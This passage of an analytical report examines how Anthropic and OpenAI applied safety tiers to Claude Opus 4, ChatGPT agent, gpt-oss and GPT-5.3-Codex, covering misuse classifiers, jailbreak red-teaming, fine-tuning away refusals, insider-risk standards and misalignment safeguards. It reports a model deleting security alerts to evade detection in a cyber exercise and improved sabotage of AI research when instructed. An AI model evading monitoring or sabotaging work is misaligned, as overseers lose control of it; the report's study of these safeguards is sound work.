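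Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world, partly because experts disagree about how much hands-on laboratory skill matters. Ho and Berg (2025) examined the same problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, three weeks after the launch. Anthropic had real evidence for doubt about Opus 4, but it also had reasons for doubt about Sonnet 4, which it cleared.

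### What the safeguards cost

The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, language models that check prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous information. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many questions, because it thought an attacker would need help with a long series of steps. It backed them up with slower monitoring, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and a process for retraining the classifiers within days or weeks of a new attack.

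The classifiers use computing power on top of what the model uses. Anthropic called this extra computing "moderate" but gave no figure in the ASL-3 report. It also gave no figure for wrongly blocked requests, saying only that it had reduced them significantly since the research stage and expected them to affect a narrow range of traffic. Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for exemptions, which Anthropic granted after checking their identity, security and record of compliance.

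To protect the model weights, Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. Staff computers could run only approved software. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the files are very large, copying them under this limit would take long enough that the company might notice a theft. At launch, 5.2 per cent of employees worked in security and related roles, near the bottom of the range Anthropic had expected. Many of the controls were standard practice at other security-conscious companies.

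The safeguards counted as finished only because Anthropic's own leaders judged them good enough. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the limits on outgoing data as preliminary and was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its security controls. It said its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect". A developer with this much control over what counts as ready can declare a tier ready earlier or later to suit the launch.

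### The change to the security standard

Anthropic revised its policy on 14 May, eight days before the launch. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which had taken effect only on 31 March, required ASL-3 controls against "most insider risk", excluding only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires controls only against "basic" insider risk, meaning risk from people without access to systems that process model weights. It excludes anyone who has lasting access to such systems or can request temporary access, classing them all as sophisticated insiders.

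In the March text, "sophisticated" described an unusually capable person working for a government. Since May, it has covered any employee with the right kind of access, including one who has no special skill and acts alone. The main text of both versions lists internal employees among the people the standard protects against, so a reader who skips the footnote would miss most of the change.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. It argued that amateurs become dangerous when large numbers of them can use an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to give them that access. It added that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model, so they have little effect on the level of risk. For the threshold on automated AI research, which calls for the same security standard, it argued that the danger generally comes from AI systems sabotaging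 work inside the company and does not depend on theft.

Critics thought Anthropic had lowered the requirement to match the security it had built. They pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many employees had access to systems that process weights, and that it might be much of the technical staff. They also doubted that a company could protect itself well against organised criminals without meeting the old requirement, because these groups often break in by taking over an employee's account. On automated research, they objected that a thief could use a stolen model to speed up AI development elsewhere.

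Anthropic's explanation also fits poorly with its ASL-3 report, published the following week. In it, the company says that thieves could run stolen weights on their own machines, beyond its monitoring, gaining the kind of persistent access that is "central to our threat model". The changelog argument holds only if theft is a minor route to misuse. It may be minor compared with jailbreaks, but Anthropic could do nothing to restrict a stolen model once it spread.

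The requirement for a second person's approval gives Anthropic a partial defence, because it applies to exactly those employees whom the revised standard excludes. Anthropic therefore still had controls on them. It may have thought these controls useful but not strong enough to support a formal claim of being highly protected. In that case, the critics would be right that Anthropic changed the standard to fit its safeguards, even if the weights did not become less secure.

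Anthropic's ASL-3 report gives no date for the company's conclusion that it could not rule out ASL-3 for Opus 4, so it is unclear whether the company complied with the broader March requirement. If it reached that conclusion before 14 May, the requirement applied to the model at that point, and Anthropic had to meet it or use interim measures. The company may have met the requirement by temporary means that it did not want to keep. If it reached the conclusion later, it had at most eight days before the launch.

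Anthropic calls the change a "minor revision" on its policy page. On launch day, Obsolete asked what a commitment was worth if the company could revise it, as it had revised its promise to define ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic has a defined process for changes. The board must approve them and consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Despite this process, Anthropic narrowed the standard six weeks after reissuing the broader version.

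A later post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that Anthropic could not meet even the narrower standard, because the weights are only as secure as the cloud companies that host them. The standard covers corporate espionage teams, which the post takes to include teams at those companies. An Anthropic security executive replied in a comment, and part of the disagreement is whether the insiders excluded by the footnote include the cloud companies' staff.

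### Later Claude models

Anthropic's decision on Sonnet 4 suggests that finished safeguards do not make designation routine. The company kept the model at ASL-2, although the classifiers were running for Opus 4 on the same day and the virology results gave it a reason to be careful. It cited Sonnet 4's lower uplift, the specialists' reports and the clear gap between the two models. The human trial had used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4, but Anthropic did not expect further testing to change its determination.

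Anthropic's decision on Sonnet 4 doesn't fit the illustrative calculation above, in which a prepared developer skips the tests, but its costs may have differed from the example's. It had already designed the tests and recruited the specialists for Opus 4, so testing a second model added little cost, whereas classifiers add a cost to every request. For a cheaper model that people use heavily, that cost may be large enough to justify trying to rule out the need for the higher tier.

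Anthropic kept its next large models under ASL-3, including Opus 4.1, an update of Opus 4 released in August 2025, and Sonnet 4.5, released in September. The table of contents in Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* lists the biological tests under a heading about ruling out ASL-4, followed by "additional" automated tests for ASL-3. A later system card lists a human uplift trial and expert questioning aimed at ASL-4, so by then Anthropic was using its most expensive tests to check for the next threshold.

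In October 2025, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, under ASL-2 rather than ASL-3, saying its tests had shown only limited risks of help with weapons. The ASL-3 safeguards had been running for almost five months, so Anthropic could have applied them to Haiku without building anything. Cost may still have mattered, because a classifier adds proportionally more to the price of a small model.

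ASL-3 therefore became the usual tier for Anthropic's more capable models, while the company still judged that a small one did not need it. Anthropic would likely have made these choices if it was following the evidence, since the large models improved and the small one stayed behind, but it might have made the same choices if it was only minimising its costs. The Sonnet line moved up a tier between May and September, but the safeguards were ready throughout that period, so their readiness alone cannot explain the change.

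Once Anthropic had settled on ASL-3 for its large models, it had little practical need for a firm answer about the threshold. Its Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, still called the Opus 4 designation "a precautionary decision" in a later account.

### Applying the four tests

The timing of the work supports the clause's defenders. Anthropic was building ASL-3 safeguards at least seven months before it designated a model, and it organised the work around the requirements in its policy. When it announced *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in 2026, it wrote that the policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards" and gave the classifiers as its example. Anthropic was assessing its own policy, but it also admitted that other parts had not worked as hoped. Commercial motives explain much of the security work but little of the work on classifiers, so the clause probably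 led Anthropic to build the classifiers earlier than it otherwise would have.

Comparing Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 helps show whether readiness changed Anthropic's decisions. Their uplift scores were close, at 1.53 and 1.70, after Deloitte applied its updated rubric to the older model. Anthropic's higher-tier safeguards were unfinished for Sonnet 3.7 and finished for Sonnet 4, yet it kept both models at ASL-2. The weak form of the readiness thesis predicts that Anthropic would have moved Sonnet 4 to the higher tier. This is only modest evidence against the weak form, because the trials were small and the models were not identical, but few other comparisons come as close to holding the danger constant.

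Comparing chemical and biological weapons within Opus 4 gives evidence that points slightly the other way. Both fall under the same threshold, but Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own on the model and did not extend its first classifiers to chemical weapons. It said that it prioritised biological risks because their consequences could be the largest, and that it had some protections against chemical risks and drew on analysis by British and American government institutes. Those priorities are reasonable, but they mean that the precautionary default had its fullest effect on the danger for which Anthropic had already built classifiers.

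The strong form of the claim is that a developer would abandon the rule before accepting a large burden. The launch barely tests this, because Anthropic already had its safeguards against misuse and there is no public sign that it halted or delayed Opus 4 to finish them. The one possible exception is protection against insiders. If Anthropic fell short of the March standard when it failed to rule out ASL-3, it would have had to choose between doing extra work and revising the standard, and it revised the standard.

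That revision is the best evidence for the critics, because it lowered a requirement just before a designation. But it changed only the tier's security standard, and Anthropic left the deployment standard as it was in March. The company could clear up much of the remaining doubt by publishing the date it decided it could not rule out ASL-3 and an assessment of its security against the March text.

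## ChatGPT agent and OpenAI's open-weight models, summer 2025

On 17 July 2025, eight weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can search the web, operate websites and run code during long tasks. OpenAI treated it as High for biological and chemical weapons. On 5 August the company published gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, and concluded that the larger one was below the High threshold.

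ChatGPT agent runs on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI can screen every exchange and ban users. It can't do either when an open-weight model runs on someone else's computer. The two decisions fit the readiness thesis, since OpenAI took precautions with the model it could protect and reached a negative finding for the one it couldn't. But OpenAI would also have made these decisions if ChatGPT agent was the more capable system.

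### How close ChatGPT agent was to o3

ChatGPT agent belongs to the same family as o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, the Safety Advisory Group determined that o3 did not reach High in any category. OpenAI added that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats, and that it expected models to cross the threshold in the near future. OpenAI had already written the same about deep research, an earlier product that searches the web and writes reports.

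Three months later, OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the new model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had chosen to be cautious. OpenAI's Boaz Barak, quoted in *gpt agent is standing by*, called ChatGPT agent the first model that the company had "classified" as High for biological risk, which sounds more like a finding than a precaution.

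The decision matches none of the three outcomes OpenAI lists for a capability review: a finding that a threshold "has been crossed", a finding that it "has not been crossed", and "deep dive research". The list is open-ended, so OpenAI broke no rule when the group recommended treating the launch as High without determining that the model was High.

ChatGPT agent did about as well as o3 on most of the biology tests. Where OpenAI tested versions it had trained not to refuse dangerous requests, the table gives the results for those versions.

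| Test | Human comparison | o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on the five stages of making a biological weapon | About 20% for experts | Above 20% at every stage | Above 20% at every stage |
| 350 virology problems, some with images | 40% on average | Above 40% | Above 40%, no higher than earlier models |
| 108 questions on errors in laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the expert consensus | 43% in April, below 42% in July | Highest score, but below 42% |
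| Obscure practical knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for the expert consensus | Between the two marks | Between the two marks |
| Ten hard questions that need a literature search | Not given | 1.5 correct on average | 4 correct |

The protocol test scores do little to explain OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI cleared o3 in April although, with web access, it narrowly beat the median expert, and designated ChatGPT agent in July although it did worse than the median expert. Between the two decisions, OpenAI had done more to keep contaminated results out of the test, which also lowered o3's score, so the agent scored higher than o3 when both were tested the same way. But the published results include no threshold that the agent met and o3 did not.

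Similar scores do not prove the two systems were equally dangerous, because some tests were badly suited to the agent. Ho and Berg explain that SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a newer version of the virology test in the table, consists of questions whose answers should not be available online. A system that has improved mainly at finding and combining sources would show little of that improvement on such questions.

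Eight staff at SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, used ChatGPT agent without refusals and judged it roughly equal to o3, except on tasks that benefit from retrieving and analysing several sources. It did better on those tasks, and they thought this gave it some qualitatively new abilities that would be particularly useful to an attacker. Two virologists who spent about ten hours probing the system found that it could handle background, experimental design and practical help in a single request more easily than earlier models.

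SecureBio's clearest numerical evidence comes from the ten literature questions, which are a small sample. If o3 had a 15 per cent chance on each question, it would get four or more right about once in 20 attempts at the set, so the agent's score is unlikely to be luck. However, SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually failed, and almost any different model would look better on them. The agent scored below o3 on two other benchmarks, apparently because the product changed during testing and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of a long search.

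OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the system. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10, and thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. They expected beginners to still need laboratory skills, and found errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work. The High threshold concerns novices, so this evidence leaves real doubt about whether the system meets it.

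OpenAI's list of capability tests for the agent does not include a trial with novices, but the company ran one to test the safeguards. Contractors with scientific training outside biology answered questions about producing anthrax and abrin, a plant toxin. Average scores on abrin were 50.5 per cent with the safeguarded agent and 44.7 per cent without the agent, while those on anthrax were 36.9 per cent and 37.8 per cent. These results suggest that the safeguarded agent gave novices little help, but they don't show how much an agent without safeguards would have helped.

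### New tools, wider access or finished safeguards

The agent's tools are a plausible reason for the designation, since SecureBio found an improvement where one would expect tools to matter. The agent's "broader user reach", which OpenAI mentions as a source of new risks, is a weaker reason because the High threshold depends on how much a model can help a novice, regardless of how many people use it.

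OpenAI itself gave a third reason, that several recent improvements could together carry a model across the threshold even if each looked minor alone. This reasoning is sensible when no test measures the threshold directly, because a company that only compares each model with the previous one may never notice the crossing. But OpenAI could have made the same argument about o3 in April, when it already thought its models were on the cusp. It did not explain why the improvements had added up by July and not before.

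The safeguards had also changed between April and July. OpenAI had launched o3 with a monitor that could block answers on biological and chemical risks. In a simulation, the monitor caught all but 4 of 309 conversations that testers had flagged as unsafe, but the test did not cover attackers who change their approach after being blocked. Because the group had found o3 below High, OpenAI did not have to produce the Safeguards Report required for a High model.

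On 18 June, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach High. It was already running initial versions of its full protection plan on many current models, including o3, and had used the experience to improve its technical systems and human review procedures. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach High. The designation came 29 days after OpenAI's announcement.

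By then OpenAI had a larger set of safeguards. A classifier checked all of the agent's traffic and passed any conversation about biology to a reasoning model, which decided whether the user could see the answer. OpenAI had also trained the model to withhold detailed help, set up procedures for banning users and fixing newly discovered attacks, and opened a reward programme for finding such attacks. It was still building a programme to give vetted biologists fuller access.

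The UK AI Security Institute tested these protections over four rounds, starting with an earlier version on o3, and found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven. If OpenAI had designated o3 at the higher tier in April, it would have had to argue that less mature safeguards were sufficient, which might have delayed the launch.

These dates are consistent with the defenders' account. OpenAI was increasing its investment in safeguards at least three months before the designation, and said it was doing so because it expected a model to reach High. Its new framework also required it to start such work once a model seemed likely to reach High. But some of the work began before that version of the framework, since OpenAI said the July safeguards built on more than a year of effort.

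The dates also fit the weak form of the readiness thesis, that a company designates a model more readily once its safeguards are finished. Between April and July, measured capability rose slightly and unevenly, while the safeguards improved a great deal. Both explanations may be true, since the agent's new abilities may have raised the doubt and the finished safeguards may have made it easy to act on.

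The designation imposed some burden. OpenAI set the safeguards to catch as much dangerous material as possible and accepted that they would sometimes block safe uses. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught about 84 per cent of the material it was meant to stop, and about 35 per cent of what it flagged did not belong in the blocked categories. In June, Heidecke had told Axios that detection needed to be close to perfect. OpenAI therefore relied on the combination of several layers of safeguards and on its ability to respond after a failure.

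It is harder to tell how much OpenAI had to do to meet the High tier's other requirements. The tier also covers chemical weapons, but the agent's two-stage monitor screened for biology-related content. High also requires security controls against theft of the model. OpenAI described these controls in July in almost the same words as in its June post, when it had no High model, and did not identify any new ones added for the designation.

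### Testing a model that anyone can retrain

For gpt-oss, unlike ChatGPT agent, a High designation would probably have ruled out the planned open release. OpenAI's framework suggests three ways to protect a model from malicious users: making it refuse reliably, monitoring its use, and limiting access to trusted people. Once the weights are published, OpenAI can no longer monitor use or limit access, and further training can remove the refusals. Controls against theft are also pointless when anyone may download the weights.

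The framework also prevented OpenAI from relying on earlier work alone. It says that releasing a model's weights can make an existing Safeguards Report inapplicable, and it calls for tests that include further training if outsiders will be able to do it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI ran such tests on the larger gpt-oss model.

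The team imagined a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing time who could retrain the model but not build one like it from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused. They then trained it to use a web browser and solve biology problems, drawing on public datasets, material from specialists, and laboratory protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. They did not release the resulting model.

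OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3 and with three open models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On OpenAI's biology tests, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on practical knowledge and did worse than o3 on the others. It exceeded the expert baseline on long questions about weapons but scored below experts at finding errors in protocols. On four SecureBio tests, it performed about as well as o3 on average.

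OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the advisory group concluded that the model did not reach High, even after this training. OpenAI cited the model's weakness on complex protocol problems and its inability to process images, which limits its use in a laboratory. SecureBio also judged the retrained model less reliable and less thorough than o3 overall.

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the highly urgent ones. In response, OpenAI added training data on protocol errors and a new test based on procedures that are not available online. No model reached 36.4 per cent on that test, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

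OpenAI then asked whether gpt-oss would make open models significantly more dangerous, even if it was below High. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model, which generally did worse than the retrained gpt-oss in SecureBio's assessment. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the testing, and OpenAI concluded that they had largely closed the gap. Wallace and colleagues had not retrained any of these rivals, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models. But they warned that a series of releases, each a small advance, could bring open models to High or Critical.

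### Precaution in July, a negative finding in August

The main weakness in the gpt-oss finding is the comparison with o3. In April, OpenAI judged o3 to be below High while describing its models as on the cusp of High. In July it applied a more cautious standard, under which a small improvement over such models was enough for a High designation. In August, Wallace and colleagues again used o3 as an example of a model below High. The fact that gpt-oss is weaker than o3 shows that it was below High by the April standard. It shows the same for the July standard only if o3 would also have been below High by that standard, and OpenAI did not say whether it would have been.

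The team cited the July decision as a reason why testing gpt-oss on biology was especially important, but they did not include ChatGPT agent in their comparisons. ChatGPT agent's advantage over o3 lay in using tools and combining sources, and anyone with a few graphics processors can add tools to an open model. The team did train gpt-oss to browse, but they acknowledged that their tools were basic and that more elaborate ones might have improved its performance. The framework treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do. This matters more for published weights because OpenAI cannot withdraw them when someone finds a better method.

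There is also good evidence that gpt-oss was less capable than ChatGPT agent. It trailed o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests despite special training, while ChatGPT agent was slightly ahead of o3. OpenAI had also rated o4-mini, a smaller hosted model released with o3, below High. After training both models not to refuse, Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss and o4-mini performed similarly on biology tests. In the July card, when its High safeguards were ready, OpenAI still rated o4-mini below High in biology. It therefore gave two models of similar ability the same rating, although it could apply its safeguards only to the hosted one.

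That comparison is the best evidence here against the weak form of the thesis, but OpenAI had already classified o4-mini in April, so the July label may only have repeated that result.

The amount of testing can also support either side. Under this calculation, a developer without usable safeguards would work harder to show that a model falls below the higher tier, and OpenAI tested gpt-oss extensively. But it would have had good reason to do so even if cost played no part in its decision, because releasing weights is irreversible and its framework required tests of this kind. The framework helped to impose the burden of testing, though a company worried about its reputation might have done much of it anyway.

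A difference in capability is enough to explain why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as higher-tier but not gpt-oss. It doesn't settle whether OpenAI would have cleared a hosted model with the same test results as readily, or whether the lack of safeguards for gpt-oss made it more willing to judge the model by comparison with o3. OpenAI could narrow the question by running the retrained gpt-oss and an unrestricted ChatGPT agent through the same tests, and by publishing the scores at which it would no longer rule out that a model had reached the higher-tier threshold.

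The release does not test the strong form, because OpenAI never concluded that it had a High model without adequate safeguards. Wallace and colleagues expected that small open models might reach High if progress continued, and thought that releasing them safely would then require new methods, such as ways to stop users from retraining a model for certain tasks. If a small open model reaches High before those methods exist, OpenAI will have to choose between treating it as High and releasing it.

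### Later models and reused safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5 in the same month as gpt-oss. It treated the reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, as High in biology and chemistry, again without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. Its explanation referred back to ChatGPT agent and used nearly the same words.

This second designation probably required much less new work. In its framework, OpenAI notes that "many safeguards can be reused across different deployments" and expects that most releases may need few new ones. The monitors, the rules about dangerous biology and the procedures for banning users can all carry over from one hosted model to the next. Only the first designation in a field is therefore good evidence of a developer's willingness to accept a burden. OpenAI kept the safeguards on gpt-5-thinking, a more capable model, but removing them would have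 carried a commercial or reputational risk.

Later models have done much better on the tests that left room for doubt in 2025. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards scored higher than any human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks. It scored 68 per cent on World-Class Biology, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. ChatGPT agent correctly answered four of ten especially hard questions from the same benchmark, so the scores are not directly comparable. Even so, a developer could hardly use results like GPT-5.6 Sol's to rule out High.

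For models this strong, the next threshold, Critical, matters more. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares developers' thresholds, notes that OpenAI has not turned its Critical threshold into a measurable standard in its published evaluations. The closest equivalent for ChatGPT agent was an exercise in which specialists from Signature Science, a company that does national security work in the life sciences, tried to design new biological threats with the model's help. They rated none of the sessions as Critical and found that the model could summarise the published literature well but gave no significant help in designing new threats that were both feasible and dangerous.

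## GPT-5.3-Codex and a tier that was only partly built, February 2026

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code during long tasks. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had already treated several models as High in biology, but the cybersecurity tier also requires protection against the model itself acting harmfully inside OpenAI. That protection was unfinished, and OpenAI argued that its framework did not yet require it.

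OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached High but could not rule it out. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Altman described a precaution as if it were a finding, as a senior figure had also done with ChatGPT agent.

### Why OpenAI could not rule out High

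A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI studied past incidents of severe harm, found that each had required the same three skills, and paired each skill with a test. The skills were finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently.

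| Test | Task | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag | Break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string | Same level | Same level |
| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit flaws in web applications without a description of them | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber range | Carry out a complete attack on a simulated network | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI considers passing them necessary but not sufficient for High, because the tests leave out active defenders and much of the clutter of a real network. *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* had described GPT-5.2-Codex as very capable in cybersecurity but below High, and OpenAI later explained that the model lacked the necessary consistency.

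The two models scored three points apart on CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI associates with consistency. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. The cyber range results are a better reason for the change. GPT-5.3-Codex solved one scenario by working out, without hints, that it needed to find and take apart a modified program. Earlier models had needed hints. But a model passes a scenario if it succeeds once in 16 attempts, so a pass is weak evidence of consistency.

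Outside tests of GPT-5.3-Codex had mixed results, which left real doubt about its abilities and gave OpenAI good reason to be cautious. The model solved none of the challenges in the most realistic set of multi-stage attacks run by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of work on hard tasks.

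### Three requirements, two of them reported as met

OpenAI's framework lists three protections for a model that is High in cybersecurity, each tied to a different step. A fourth item, support for better cyberdefence policies and tools, is not tied to any step.

| Requirement | When it applies | What OpenAI reported in February |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls against theft | During development | In place, described in general terms |
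| Safeguards against misuse | Before external deployment | Sufficient, according to the Safety Advisory Group |
| Safeguards against a misaligned model | Before large-scale internal deployment | Not required for this model |

The security controls probably needed no new work, because OpenAI's High tier for biology already required the same standard. OpenAI covered them in two short paragraphs, one of which still refers to the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", wording apparently left over from the July 2025 card. The paragraphs do not go through the practices its framework lists, such as independent audits and strict limits on access.

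OpenAI put much more effort into preventing misuse. It said the work took months, and it summarised the internal Safeguards Report on which the advisory group had based its approval. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and checked prompts and answers with a two-stage monitor like the one it built for biology. It could restrict or ban accounts, and it launched a programme that gave verified security professionals fuller access. OpenAI explained in *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, that it would route high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2.

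These safeguards had known weaknesses. Outside testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks against the monitor and found six that worked on every example. OpenAI decided the six should not block the launch and said it would fix them later. The UK AI Security Institute built another universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, this jailbreak succeeded on about 78 per cent of a set of forbidden requests. OpenAI thought the risk was low enough because an attacker who got past one layer would still face account-level monitoring and bans.

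The safeguards also burdened users. On deliberately hard examples, only 24 per cent of the answers the monitor flagged belonged in the restricted categories. Security professionals were likely to trigger the monitor often because they do much of the same work as attackers. Heavy users had to verify their identity to keep full access.

OpenAI was still working on the third requirement. It had been monitoring its employees' use of Codex for five months, but the checks ran after the model had acted. OpenAI conceded that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". It added in a note that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It wrote that it had meant High cyber capability to require these safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it had no evidence that the model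 had such autonomy.

### The Midas Project's complaint

Five days after the launch, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking a framework that California law now required it to follow. The group said OpenAI had triggered the High tier without putting the safeguards against misalignment in place. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

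OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law. A spokesperson said the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that he had read the documents and the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI's system card describes monitoring of "all internal Codex usage", which makes it hard to argue that few employees used the model. OpenAI did not make that argument in its defense.

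### Two readings of one table row

The disputed row has columns for the capability threshold, the associated risk and the safeguards. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" are in the risk column, where they introduce the danger that a model could bypass sandboxing or monitoring and so undermine OpenAI's control over every other risk. The safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before large-scale internal deployment, with no mention of autonomy.

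The critics read the row as saying that a model that meets the threshold needs everything in the last column, and that the middle column explains why. The sentence that introduces the table supports them, because OpenAI promises there to set out thresholds, risks and "safeguards for those thresholds". OpenAI reads each safeguard as belonging to a particular risk, so if the risk needs two ingredients and the model has only one, the safeguard isn't needed. The heading of the last column, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", gives this reading some support.

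The row on long-range autonomy also counts against OpenAI's reading. It appears in a second table, for abilities that OpenAI is still researching, and proposes requiring a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. That row already covers a model that is both autonomous and High in cybersecurity, so on OpenAI's reading the separate cybersecurity requirement adds little beyond specifying the step at which it applies. On the critics' reading, the cybersecurity requirement covers models that are High in cybersecurity but not known to be autonomous.

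The second passage is in an appendix on how to protect against a misaligned model. The appendix lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one of five claims a developer can use to show that its protection is sufficient, and suggests tests that "show the model cannot act autonomously" as evidence. Lack of autonomy is therefore a way to meet the requirement, and there would be little reason to list it if it also exempted a developer from the requirement.

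AI Lab Watch, an outside reader, had taken the text in much the same way in its 2025 review, before anyone had a stake in the answer. It described cybersecurity as the only category that "triggers safeguards against misalignment", though a passing remark can't settle the point. Overall, the critics' reading is the better one. OpenAI may still have meant what it says it meant, since a drafter can easily put a condition in the wrong column.

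### Caution about hacking but not about autonomy

The choice of reading matters mainly because it changes the burden of proof. Under the appendix, OpenAI would have had to show that the model could not act autonomously, whereas under its own reading it was enough that nobody had shown that the model could. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

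In the same document, OpenAI treated doubt about the model's hacking ability as a reason to apply safeguards, but treated doubt about its autonomy as a reason not to apply them. If OpenAI had followed its precautionary practice in both cases, it would have needed the third protection even on its own reading of the table.

The two abilities also overlap. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient for a High-level harm such as a cyberattack. In February it said it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate complete cyber operations at the High level, which makes it hard to be confident that the model lacks long-range autonomy. However, the definition of autonomy also includes deceiving people where an attack requires it, which the cyber range does not seem to test.

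The rest of the evidence on autonomy is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the cyber range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario the model found a stray key, used it to get into the security monitoring system and deleted the alerts it had set off. Evading detection was part of that exercise, so this shows ability rather than a wish to escape oversight. However, the model failed on Irregular's multi-stage attacks, and OpenAI concluded that it was below High for automating AI research.

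Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex had low rates of covert behaviour but was better than GPT-5.2-Codex at sabotaging AI research when instructed to, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.66. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI relied largely on such an argument to justify leaving out the third protection, though it also cited signs that the model had little inclination to misbehave.

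### What California law adds

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, five weeks before the launch. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the developer sets its capability thresholds and applies protections. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the law counts a developer as large if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

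The law lets the developer decide how strict its promises are. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that a company basically has to adopt a plan of its choice, describe it honestly and follow it until the company changes it. The company also may not make misleading statements about its compliance. National Law Review explains that only the attorney general can seek the penalties and that private groups cannot sue over noncompliance. The Midas Project could therefore publicise its complaint but not sue OpenAI over it.

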